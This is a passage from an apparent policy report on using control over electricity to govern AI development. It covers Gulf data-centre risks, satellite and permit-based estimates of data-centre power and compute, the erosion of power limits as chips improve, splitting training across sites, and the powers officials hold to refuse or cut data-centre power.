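The Gulf's electricity supply is limited. All the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, and the Abu Dhabi campus would use 44 terawatt-hours a year at full power, more than 5% of that. The war between the United States and Iran has also made the Gulf a riskier place to build. In March 2026, Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. In the Carnegie model, a long war that delays construction by a year and raises building and insurance costs drops the UAE from first place to sixth.

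Even without a war, a Gulf state that supplies all the electricity still has to import the chips. The United States can refuse to sell them, or attach conditions, as long as nobody else makes chips as good. The host gains influence over the American companies that build there, because it can tax them, inspect their sites and decide who uses the compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the host's position to that of OPEC's oil exporters. They think a country with even a single-digit share of the world's AI compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. The comparison works only for compute that already exists, since a host that carried out the threat once would have trouble attracting the next data centre.

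### Who would gain if power mattered more

Many American analysts expect that the United States would have less influence if power mattered more than chips. Maryam Cope makes this case in CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, named for her idea that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by how efficiently whole systems turn it into useful work. If China can make its own chips, even inefficient ones, she expects American choke points to erode from "hard stops" into "cost taxes". The extra power that Huawei's hardware needs is one such tax. She thinks export controls can give the United States time to build power supplies at home and work with energy-rich allies. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly predicts that regions combining clean energy, efficient cooling and fast networks will gain a lasting advantage.

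On this view America's position would be weak, because it could not deny China electricity and China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that adding the output of American allies and India would close the gap, but this would not let the United States withhold power from China. Cope thinks the United States would still compete well because of its strength in software, cloud operations and the design of complete systems.

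The argument is weakest on timing. Cope calls power the binding constraint on AI progress. That may be true of some American sites, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. If so, China is still limited by chips, and the United States can still put pressure on it by withholding them. That leverage will weaken when China can make enough good chips, and American policy on data-centre power will have little effect on that.

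The shift could also be welcome, because it would make each government better able to govern the developers on its own territory. Much of the legal machinery already exists, since governments regulate energy supply, as Gao and colleagues point out. AI compute is also concentrated in a few countries, even though electricity is not. In 2025 about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14% were in China, so the two governments could have reached almost nine tenths of them by each acting only on its own grid. Neither would have needed the cooperation of Taiwan or the Netherlands, which American chip controls require.

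That concentration could change if one of the two used its control over electricity strictly. According to the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, or 5.5% of its value. That is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. The delay would also move the United States from second place in the ranking to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Companies would have good reason to build there instead, and the American government would have authority over fewer of them.

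Because developers value speed, a government can also offer them faster approval in exchange for meeting conditions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades, and they expect governments that can shorten the wait to have a lot of freedom in setting the terms. Their list does not include rules on how a company trains its models, but a government could add them. A developer would rationally accept any condition less burdensome than the delay it avoided. The government must be able to connect sites faster than its rivals, so this approach suits the UAE or Texas better than Germany.

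A government that can use electricity to govern AI developers may not want to. China's provinces used electricity to help their AI companies grow, and the Carnegie paper recommends quicker grid connections so that democracies stay ahead of China. A government that believes it is in a race is unlikely to cut power to its own leading developer unless its rival does the same. The two governments could agree on limits that each would enforce through its own grid, without controlling anything on the other's territory. Each would then need a way to check from outside how much power the other's data centres were using.

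## How visible large power use is

Researchers estimate the power use of individual data centres from commercial satellite images and public documents. They can estimate a large site's power fairly well, but its compute is harder to estimate because they have to work out which chips are inside.

### What an outsider can see

The Abilene site covers 3.5 square kilometres, and a project of that size is visible to satellites early in construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the ground often, and their images are free. Their ten-metre pixels are enough to show when builders clear land and put up roofs. Commercial images with 30-centimetre pixels show individual fans.

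Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute compiles its open database of the largest sites, describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands on the roof or around the buildings. Backup generators form rows of plain boxes along the walls. A substation sits nearby. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab with transformers and cables, while in China it is often under a roof. A warehouse can cover as much ground, but it has trucks and loading bays around its edges.

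Heat is another sign. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started running. Satellites can also take thermal images. The sharpest commercial thermal satellite, HotSat-2, has been in orbit since March 2026 and can resolve details of 3.5 metres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, since the chips inside run constantly.

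Fuel supply is hard to overlook at this scale. A gas plant needs a pipeline with an approved route, and diesel would need a fleet of trucks. A litre of diesel yields about four kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a gigawatt site running on it would burn about six million litres a day, enough to fill about 200 road tankers.

American sites can also be traced through official documents. Backup generators pollute the air, so their owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application states the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Tax agreements and building permits provide more information. In 2024 MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, reported its large new customers, many of them data centres.

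Images and documents are most useful together, because each can expose errors in the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two examples. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data centre were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A satellite image from October showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines it was allowed by then.

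### From cooling towers to compute

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

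- power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- total site power = power of computing equipment × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting add. It is between 1 and the peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

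One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model predicts that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. As an independent check, a permit states that they handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which equals 212 megawatts at the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons a minute. Dividing 210.5 by an overhead factor between 1 and 1.2 leaves 175 to 210 megawatts for the building's computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts for the whole site.

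The next step is from power to chips:

- number of chips = power of computing equipment ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 accounts for the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. In Omaha, this leaves about 136 megawatts for the AI chips. Because images don't show which chips they are, Epoch AI infers the type from its records of which company bought which chips and when, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For Omaha, this gives a mix of four versions of Google's TPU.

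The site's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed on their data sheets. Epoch AI expresses it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, about 2×10^15 operations per second. Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents. The site's estimated cost is $9 billion, which is its power multiplied by $38 a watt.

### How far to trust the estimates

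In theory, the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can remove different amounts of heat depending on how the owner runs it. In practice, it has been much more accurate. Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was nearly exact in both. Where Epoch AI had only another estimate to compare, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same data, so these comparisons overstate its accuracy. A better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its figures for computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Omaha, that means roughly 170 to 330 megawatts.

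Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once treated air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for its size. Epoch's model also can't yet analyse Amazon's standard buildings, because their cooling is hard to see from above.

Epoch AI reduces these errors by combining sources. For Abilene it has six estimates of each building's total power, based on the substations, the cooling, the chips and direct reports. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147. For Memphis it calculated 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. The Federation of American Scientists cites this as a success, though someone who had worked on Epoch AI's database wrote its report.

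Even specialists who study the same campuses can disagree. According to datacenterrichness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana to be the first campus with a gigawatt of computing equipment, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some sites are missing because they are hard to detect, but the researchers also concentrate on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leave out those that opened before 2024. They acknowledge that many sites under 100 megawatts are missing, and that together these could hold a significant amount of compute.

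Finding a site is harder than measuring it. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company statements, permits or social media, then looks for it in overhead images. For example, it first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. The researchers searched satellite images of one county there, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists warns that without such a lead, even a very large data centre may look too ordinary to stand out.

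### What power cannot show

Compute per megawatt varies a great deal from site to site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The table compares that site with Omaha, using Epoch AI's estimates and projections.

| Site | Power of computing equipment | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
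| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 351 MW | 141,000 | 400 |

An analyst who knew only how much power these sites use would expect Horinger to have about 70% of Omaha's compute, but it has about 40%. By 2028, one site would have six times the compute of the other while drawing nearly the same power. Estimating compute from power requires knowing which chips a site uses, and Epoch AI learns this mainly from chip sales. A government that stopped tracking chips and relied on power would lose the information it needs to make that estimate.

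Observers can also learn little from power data about what the chips are doing. In its database, Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one that may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, and doesn't try to separate these uses. Training causes rapid power swings that can be a hint, but seeing them requires a meter at the site. An owner who rents out chips may also have several kinds of work running at once.

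Satellite images also don't identify the developer using a data center. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns the chips there. Identifying the user is harder for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute from cloud providers under arrangements that are often secret. Even a perfect satellite image would therefore not be enough to enforce a rule that applied to one developer's training runs.

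The three visible features separate data centres from warehouses, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to tell an AI data centre from another kind, so analysts usually need other evidence to claim that a site runs AI. They can also overestimate a data centre's power by counting a substation that serves a nearby factory.

Chip counts measure the amount of compute directly and show much better than electricity meters whether it is for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Customs records help to show which countries the chips went to, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database of chip imports built on these records. But chip counts don't distinguish chips in use from chips in a warehouse, and an owner's total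 does not show how many chips are in any one building. Power data are good at filling these gaps because they show where the chips are and whether anyone can switch them on. Neither method shows whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' questions.

### Energy in proposals for checking agreements

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to verify an agreement to limit AI. A country could use five of them without the other side's permission, including remote sensing and energy monitoring. Energy monitoring could mean obtaining grid data through espionage or placing devices that measure activity on the grid. A country that knows the total energy reaching a data centre can estimate the number of operations performed there and compare it with the agreed limit.

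As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues mention economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth and suspected that officials had exaggerated the growth. Although the comparison is apt, it weakens the proposal, because electricity data gave those economists grounds for suspicion but no corrected figure. Wasil and colleagues also say that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations, and that converting energy use into a count of computing operations needs more research.

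Part of the difficulty is knowing how far below their rated speed the chips are running. Training runs commonly achieve about half of the theoretical maximum, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). An inspector who assumed half when the developer reached 70% would underestimate the computation by more than a quarter.

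Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 interviews with experts, base their scheme on accounting for chips because accounting for all uses of electricity would intrude on far more people. They use power measurement more narrowly, inside data centres that a country has already declared. The owner reports what the chips did over some period. Sensors record how much power the chips drew, and the inspector uses this to estimate how many operations they performed. If the reported work accounts for far fewer operations than the estimate, the owner has to explain the difference.

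The precision of power measurements depends on where the sensors are. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but the inspector then has to subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and the network, and each subtraction adds error. A sensor on every chip avoids this but requires making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack is a compromise. The sensors must also resist tampering, and Baker and colleagues think the technical parts of their scheme will be possible to circumvent until much more research is done.

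They treat satellite images only as a supplement, along with the use of power patterns to tell training from deployment. Images can't show that a country has no undeclared data centres, and power patterns are too coarse to check compliance with a rule about a particular kind of training. Inspectors can still use images to decide where to look. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan its visits.

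Enforcing an agreement would require finding sites smaller than those satellites find easily. Baker and colleagues want an agreement to cover any use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. At the ratios in the table above, 5,000 H100-equivalents need 6 to 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite imagery suitable for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

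### A gigawatt campus

A campus that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide. Many of its thousands of builders work for outside contractors, which makes them hard to vet, and its cooling equipment stands in the open. Epoch AI therefore considers the popular comparison with the secret Manhattan Project misleading. Companies also announce campuses of this size to impress investors or customers.

Land clearing and grid requests come well before the first chip arrives, so a government has time to attach conditions while the owner still needs its approval. Officials can't learn from these signs who will use the finished data center campus or for what, and would have to require the owner to disclose that.

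### A 20-megawatt hall

A hall with 20 megawatts of computing equipment in an ordinary industrial area would probably go unnoticed from above. Just one of Omaha's seven cooling towers could remove 30 megawatts of heat, and many factories have a cooling tower. The building may also be years old, with no construction to observe.

The local utility would know about a large new AI data centre, because the site needs a suitable connection and gets a monthly bill. In the EU, the operator would also have to report its energy use to the authorities. The utility would see a large, fairly steady load, which could equally belong to a cold store, a chemical plant, an ordinary data centre or a cryptocurrency mine. A government could ask every such customer what it does and send inspectors to those whose answers seem doubtful. This is feasible at home, but a government has no right to see customers' bills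 in another country.

Such a hall is large enough to matter. At the ratios for Horinger and Omaha, it would hold about 9,500 to 17,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half their rated speed, they would complete 10^26 operations, the size of a recent frontier training run, in ten weeks to four months. Newer chips would take less time on the same power.

### A state that does not want to be watched

Outsiders can learn a lot about a site even in a country that publishes little. Epoch AI had no permits to work from, so it studied the Horinger campus using satellite images, its cooling model and Huawei's disclosures. One report suggests the campus may eventually grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI calls this unconfirmed.

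Horinger is not a secret, though, and nobody has shown that these methods would find a site of the same size that its owner was trying to hide. A state controls its own permits, utility records and much of its press, so outsiders would lose most of the leads they normally have before they check satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot be ruled out with full confidence. Such a site would draw 120 to 210 megawatts at the ratios in the table.

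Chip counts limit how much compute could be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* could not immediately trace 4.5 million chips to an owner, but expects that further work would identify all but perhaps a million. That is a loose limit by itself, but if each of those chips needed as much power as an H100-equivalent does in Omaha, a single hidden site containing them all would draw more than a gigawatt and be very hard to miss. Counting chips and monitoring power use together therefore rule out more than either does alone. The limit is less reliable for a state that makes its own chips, because outsiders have to estimate its production.

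An outside government depends mostly on people to find undeclared sites below that size. Baker and colleagues suggest using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and they think people such as construction workers, maintenance staff and employees of the power supplier might know about a site. The nuclear agency has often learned of violations from national governments rather than through its own work. A tip or a suspicious image would then have to lead to an inspection, which the state could refuse. Under the nuclear rules, other countries can treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, but this works only if the state has already agreed to be inspected.

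## How long a limit on power would hold as chips improve

Suppose a government knows how much power every large AI data centre uses and can enforce a limit on it. The limit restricts AI only as far as it restricts computation, and each new generation of chips does more computation per megawatt.

### From megawatts to operations

A site's power, its chips and the length of a training run together determine how many operations the run can use:

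- operations = site power ÷ overhead × chip efficiency × share of peak speed × time

The overhead is the power of the whole site divided by the rated power of its AI chips. It is larger than PUE because it also covers the rest of the computing equipment. Epoch AI uses 2.5, an estimate based on a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 racks. Chip efficiency is operations per joule at the chip's rated speed, and the share of peak speed is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), published by the American non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI, puts this share at 30–40% for most large training runs.

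Suppose a developer wants to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a recent frontier model's, in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). It uses Nvidia H100s that reach 35% of their peak speed.

- average speed = 10^26 FLOP ÷ 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 1.2×10^19 FLOP per second
- rated speed of the chips = average speed ÷ 0.35 ≈ 3.3×10^19 FLOP per second
- power of the chips = rated speed ÷ 1.4×10^12 FLOP per second per watt ≈ 24 megawatts
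- power of the site = 24 megawatts × 2.5 ≈ 59 megawatts

The run needs about 34,000 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would need only 6 megawatts.

These figures depend on inputs that an outsider has to guess. EPRI allows about 1,500 watts of site power for each 700-watt H100, or 2.1 times the chip's own power. At that ratio, the same run needs 35 megawatts if the chips reach half their peak speed, but it needs 69 megawatts if the ratio is 2.5 and the chips reach 30% of peak speed. So even an inspector who knew exactly which chips a site had could be wrong by a factor of two.

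The number of operations a chip performs per joule also depends on the length of the numbers it uses. The H100's efficiency in this example is for 16-bit numbers. Some developers have begun training partly with 8-bit numbers, which on paper doubles the operations per joule, although EPRI doubts that developers will get the full gain. The formula gives 5.6×10^20 FLOP per second for a gigawatt of H100s, but Epoch AI's figure for the one-gigawatt Abilene site is 2×10^21. Abilene's newer chips explain a factor of about 1.6, and shorter numbers probably explain most of the rest.

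A limit on power restricts only the speed of a calculation, so a developer with half the power can do the same run in twice the time. Recent frontier runs have taken around 100 days, and the longest that EPRI found among large models took 180 days. EPRI cites an estimate that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. A developer who accepted a 14-month run could train the example model on 14 megawatts.

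### What ten years of better chips do to a limit

If chip efficiency improves 40% a year, it grows 29-fold in ten years, and the run that needed 59 megawatts would then need about 2. A site that a government has capped at one gigawatt can perform about 1.7×10^27 operations in 100 days with H100s. Ten years later, with new chips and the same power, it could perform about 5×10^28 in the same time.

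A limit on spending would also weaken. If price-performance keeps improving 49% a year, as it has for chips bought since 2023, a fixed budget for chips will buy 54 times as much compute after ten years. The table also gives a lower estimate for each trend.

| What stays fixed | Yearly improvement | Compute after 5 years | Compute after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the site | 26% | 3 times | 10 times |
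| Power of the site | 40% | 5 times | 29 times |
| Chip budget | 30% | 4 times | 14 times |
| Chip budget | 49% | 7 times | 54 times |

A limit on power weakens more slowly than a limit on spending, according to the most recent figures for each. This advantage is uncertain, because it disappears if price-performance grows only 30% a year and efficiency grows 40%, the rates EPRI assumes when it treats power per dollar as roughly constant. The newest Nvidia chips suggest that both limits would weaken more slowly. The B200, which began shipping about two years after the H100, is 62% more efficient, a gain of 27% a year.

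Physics restricts how far more efficient chips can weaken a power limit in the long run. EPRI cites an estimate that processors of today's kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient before they reach theoretical limits, with a median of 200. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years. After that, better chips would no longer weaken the power limit unless manufacturers found a different way to compute.

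A government could lower the limit as chips improved. If chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, the government would have to cut the limit by 29% a year to hold a site's compute constant, from one gigawatt to 35 megawatts after ten years. The owner would have to leave most of an expensive building idle, and other countries would find the site harder to monitor, because satellite imagery works best for sites above 50 to 100 megawatts. A limit on computing operations would avoid the yearly cuts, but officials would have to know which chips each site used.

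A tight limit might also speed up its own erosion, because developers and chip makers would have more reason to improve efficiency.

### Better algorithms and the spread of capabilities

Better algorithms also reduce the power that training needs. According to EPRI, they have cut the compute a language model needs for a given performance by a factor of about three each year over the past decade. If this continues and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. After three years, a developer could match the 59-megawatt run with about 0.8 megawatts, the power that a few of today's racks use.

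That calculation assumes that a long-run average will hold, but gains of this size have happened in individual cases. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 22 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute and around 3 megawatts to train a model that matched or beat it on standard tests.

The important question for regulators is who gains from this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two simultaneous effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

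The performance of an AI model can be modeled with two functions. Price-performance turns an investment into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency turns those operations into performance. Both improve over time, so performance rises at every level of investment. The same holds for power if watts replace dollars and energy efficiency replaces price-performance. Over time, a fixed number of megawatts produces better models, and reaching a given level of performance takes fewer megawatts.

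If a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, the developer with the most compute reaches it first, medium-sized companies reach it some years later, and individuals eventually follow. By then the largest developer has moved on to capabilities that nobody else has, and its lead can widen if its spending grows faster than everyone else's.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute addresses the most severe risks, "at least for a time". During that time, governments can study a new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. The largest developers can help by using their stronger models defensively, for instance to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. This may not work in biology, where Pilz, Heim and Brown think an attacker with a weaker model could have the advantage.

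The leaders' advantage also depends on bigger models remaining more useful. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and extra compute barely improves it. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, smaller developers catch up and a limit on large sites no longer covers everyone who has it. The number of actors able to break a long pause also grows every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown think an extended pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even this might not be enough.

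### The power of the largest runs

Defenders of power limits can reply that the largest runs have used much more power each year despite the improvement in chips. Epoch AI's estimates show the trend:

| Model | Developer | Published | Power for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 4.8 MW |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 19 MW |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 2024 | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 110 MW |

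Training power grew 23-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 3 in under five years, or about 1.9-fold a year. EPRI finds that it grew 2.1-fold a year over 15 years across the ten largest models at any time. A limit of 50 megawatts would have had no effect on GPT-4 but would have forced xAI to train Grok 3 more slowly or on fewer chips. The limit would have become stricter for leading developers over those years, even though chips were improving.

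EPRI explains this growth with a simple division:

- growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

If each year training compute grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, the power a run needs grows about 2.3-fold. EPRI expects compute to keep growing 4.2-fold a year and efficiency to rise 33–52% a year, with the higher figure allowing for a switch to 8-bit numbers. It expects runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, because developers can't wait much longer for their models. Longer runs spread the work over more days, so power has to grow faster if run length grows more slowly.

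The power drawn by the largest run would therefore grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching one to two gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Sixteen gigawatts is more than 1% of generating capacity in the United States. The low end of the 2028 forecast looks reachable, since Epoch AI estimates the power of a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI also reports that the power of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year.

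A 2024 forecast gives a similar answer for 2030. Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. On H100s, that run would need about 118 gigawatts for 100 days. Seven years of 40% annual gains in energy efficiency after the H100's release would reduce that to about 11 gigawatts, which is within EPRI's range.

Neither forecast shows that utilities and turbine makers can supply that much power. EPRI leaves supply limits out of its model and is unsure whether a ten-gigawatt training run will be feasible by 2030. It also considers fourfold annual growth in compute almost certain to slow by the 2030s, because power that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in a decade.

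While the growth lasts, a fixed limit on power would slow the leading developers. Once they reached it and could not make their training runs any longer, their compute would grow only as fast as chip efficiency, 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. Algorithms add a further threefold gain each year, so effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year under the limit and 12.6-fold without it. A developer under the limit would need a little over five years to make the progress it would otherwise make in three. The delay could be longer, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. In 2024 OpenAI expected to spend $1 billion on compute for research, $3 billion on training and $2 billion on serving users, according to a report that EPRI cites.

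To constrain the largest training runs, a limit on power would have to be well below what the largest sites use. Pilz and colleagues found in a survey of AI supercomputers that, throughout 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A cap that halved the power of the biggest site would still have left enough for the biggest run several times over, though less for experiments and for serving users.

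### Splitting a run across sites

A developer can also stay under a per-site power limit by training one model across several sites. The chips in a run exchange results constantly, so a lot of data must travel between the sites, and long distances delay it. EPRI nevertheless considers it possible in principle to synchronize sites thousands of miles apart.

Developers already split training across sites over shorter distances. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models in data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and it has reportedly linked other clusters 25 to 80 kilometres apart. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 across several sites. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier training runs would need networked clusters drawing five gigawatts by 2027, and it expected these to be spread over several locations.

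Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a ten-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw about 830 megawatts, less than some aluminium smelters do. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they split runs this way, because splitting a run adds engineering work and needs new fibre-optic links. A strict limit on each site's power would give them a reason to split runs sooner.

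Suppose a rule applies to sites above 100 megawatts. A developer could avoid it by splitting a one-gigawatt run among eleven sites of 91 megawatts. If the threshold were 20 megawatts, the developer would need at least 50 sites to avoid the rule, but the rule would also cover many ordinary data centres and factories.

There is probably a limit to how finely a training run can be split. An expert quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, although training across several small data centres might work. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years over a typical home internet connection with the simplest method. Companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have cut the amount of data that computers need to exchange,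 and have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet, compared with V3's 671 billion.

A government could respond by adding up the power that each developer uses at all its sites. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect analysts to start measuring a company's total compute instead of its largest supercomputer. Power data don't show which developer rents the chips at a site, so the government would also need records from cloud companies, including foreign ones if a run crossed a border.

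Serving users is even easier to divide among sites, since each copy of a finished model runs on a few chips, so a limit on each site's power would hardly affect it. A limit on a developer's total power would restrict it, because the amount of compute also determines how many copies of a model can run at once.

### Before and after a site is built

Before a data centre is built, when the developer has not yet spent much, a government can refuse it power or grant power on conditions. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so this period is short. But sites often open in phases, and a government that must approve each phase can attach conditions more than once. Abilene, for example, started with about 200 megawatts on the way to 1.2 gigawatts.

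Once a site is built, the remaining leverage is the threat to cut its power, which would leave expensive chips idle. But a power cut can't undo a finished training run, and the developer can copy the model to another site.

An approval set in megawatts also allows more computing over time. If chips' energy efficiency improves 40% a year and the owner of a gigawatt site replaces its chips after five years, the new ones perform more than five times as many operations on the same power. The owner doesn't need the utility's permission to replace them, because the site draws no more electricity than before. A government that wants a say in the replacement would have to write that into the original approval, for example by requiring the owner to report new chips or apply again before installing them.

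### If transformative AI arrives in two years or in twenty

How useful power limits are depends on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A limit buys time, and the amount can be estimated for a developer that stays under it:

- delay in years = log(power the developer would have used ÷ power it may use) ÷ log(yearly gain per watt)

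Suppose a government allows a developer a tenth of the power it wanted. If only chips improve, by 40% a year, the developer needs almost seven years to make up the difference. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it needs about 1.6 years.

If transformative AI is two years away, a delay of 1.6 years is large compared with the time left. But developers would probably train such a system at sites that already have power or are under construction, so refusing new connections would achieve little. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run. A training run of one to two gigawatts, which EPRI expects by 2028, would use only 3–7% of that. The government would instead need immediate authority to cut or ration power at existing sites.

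With twenty years to prepare, officials could attach conditions to several generations of data centres and negotiate agreements with other governments. But controlling a given number of megawatts would restrict training much less. Even if algorithms did not improve and efficiency levelled off at 200 times today's, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 0.3 megawatts. The power of the largest runs would also have stopped doubling long before then, because another 20 years at that rate would take it far beyond the world's electricity supply. A government could still use power to limit how many copies of an advanced model ran in its territory, but not to decide who could train a model of today's size.

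## Who can refuse, delay or cut a data centre's power

Officials in many places can already refuse a data centre electricity, delay its connection, or order it to use less. They mostly got these powers to keep the grid running, hold down household bills or meet climate targets. The table lists the main powers as they stood in early December 2026. Curtailing a customer means cutting the power it may use, and a moratorium is a temporary ban on new projects.

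| Who holds the power, and what they can do | Trigger | Sites covered | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, the Texas grid operator: make a site run on backup generators or curtail it | A power shortage, after ERCOT has used nearly all its reserves | Above 75 MW, with backup for at least half of demand | No known use |
| Texas utilities: disconnect large customers | ERCOT orders forced outages | High-voltage customers connected after 2025 | No known use on these customers |
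| Governor of Texas: pause connections and permits through state agencies | The governor's own directive | 75 MW or more for connections, all data centres for permits | Yes, from August 2026 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC): accept or reject the rules of six regional grid operators | A filing, or FERC's own order | Depends on the rule, often 50 MW or more | Yes, October 2026 |
| US cities and counties: refuse or pause building approvals | An application, or a vote | Depends on the local rule | Yes, in many states |
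| Ireland's energy regulator: make data centres supply their own new generation | A request for a grid connection | New data centres | Policy adopted |
| Singapore's government: choose which projects get capacity | A call for applications | All new capacity, at least 200 MW in total | Yes |
| European Union: require yearly energy reports | Each year | 500 kW of computing equipment or more | Yes, but it can't refuse or cut power |

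### Texas

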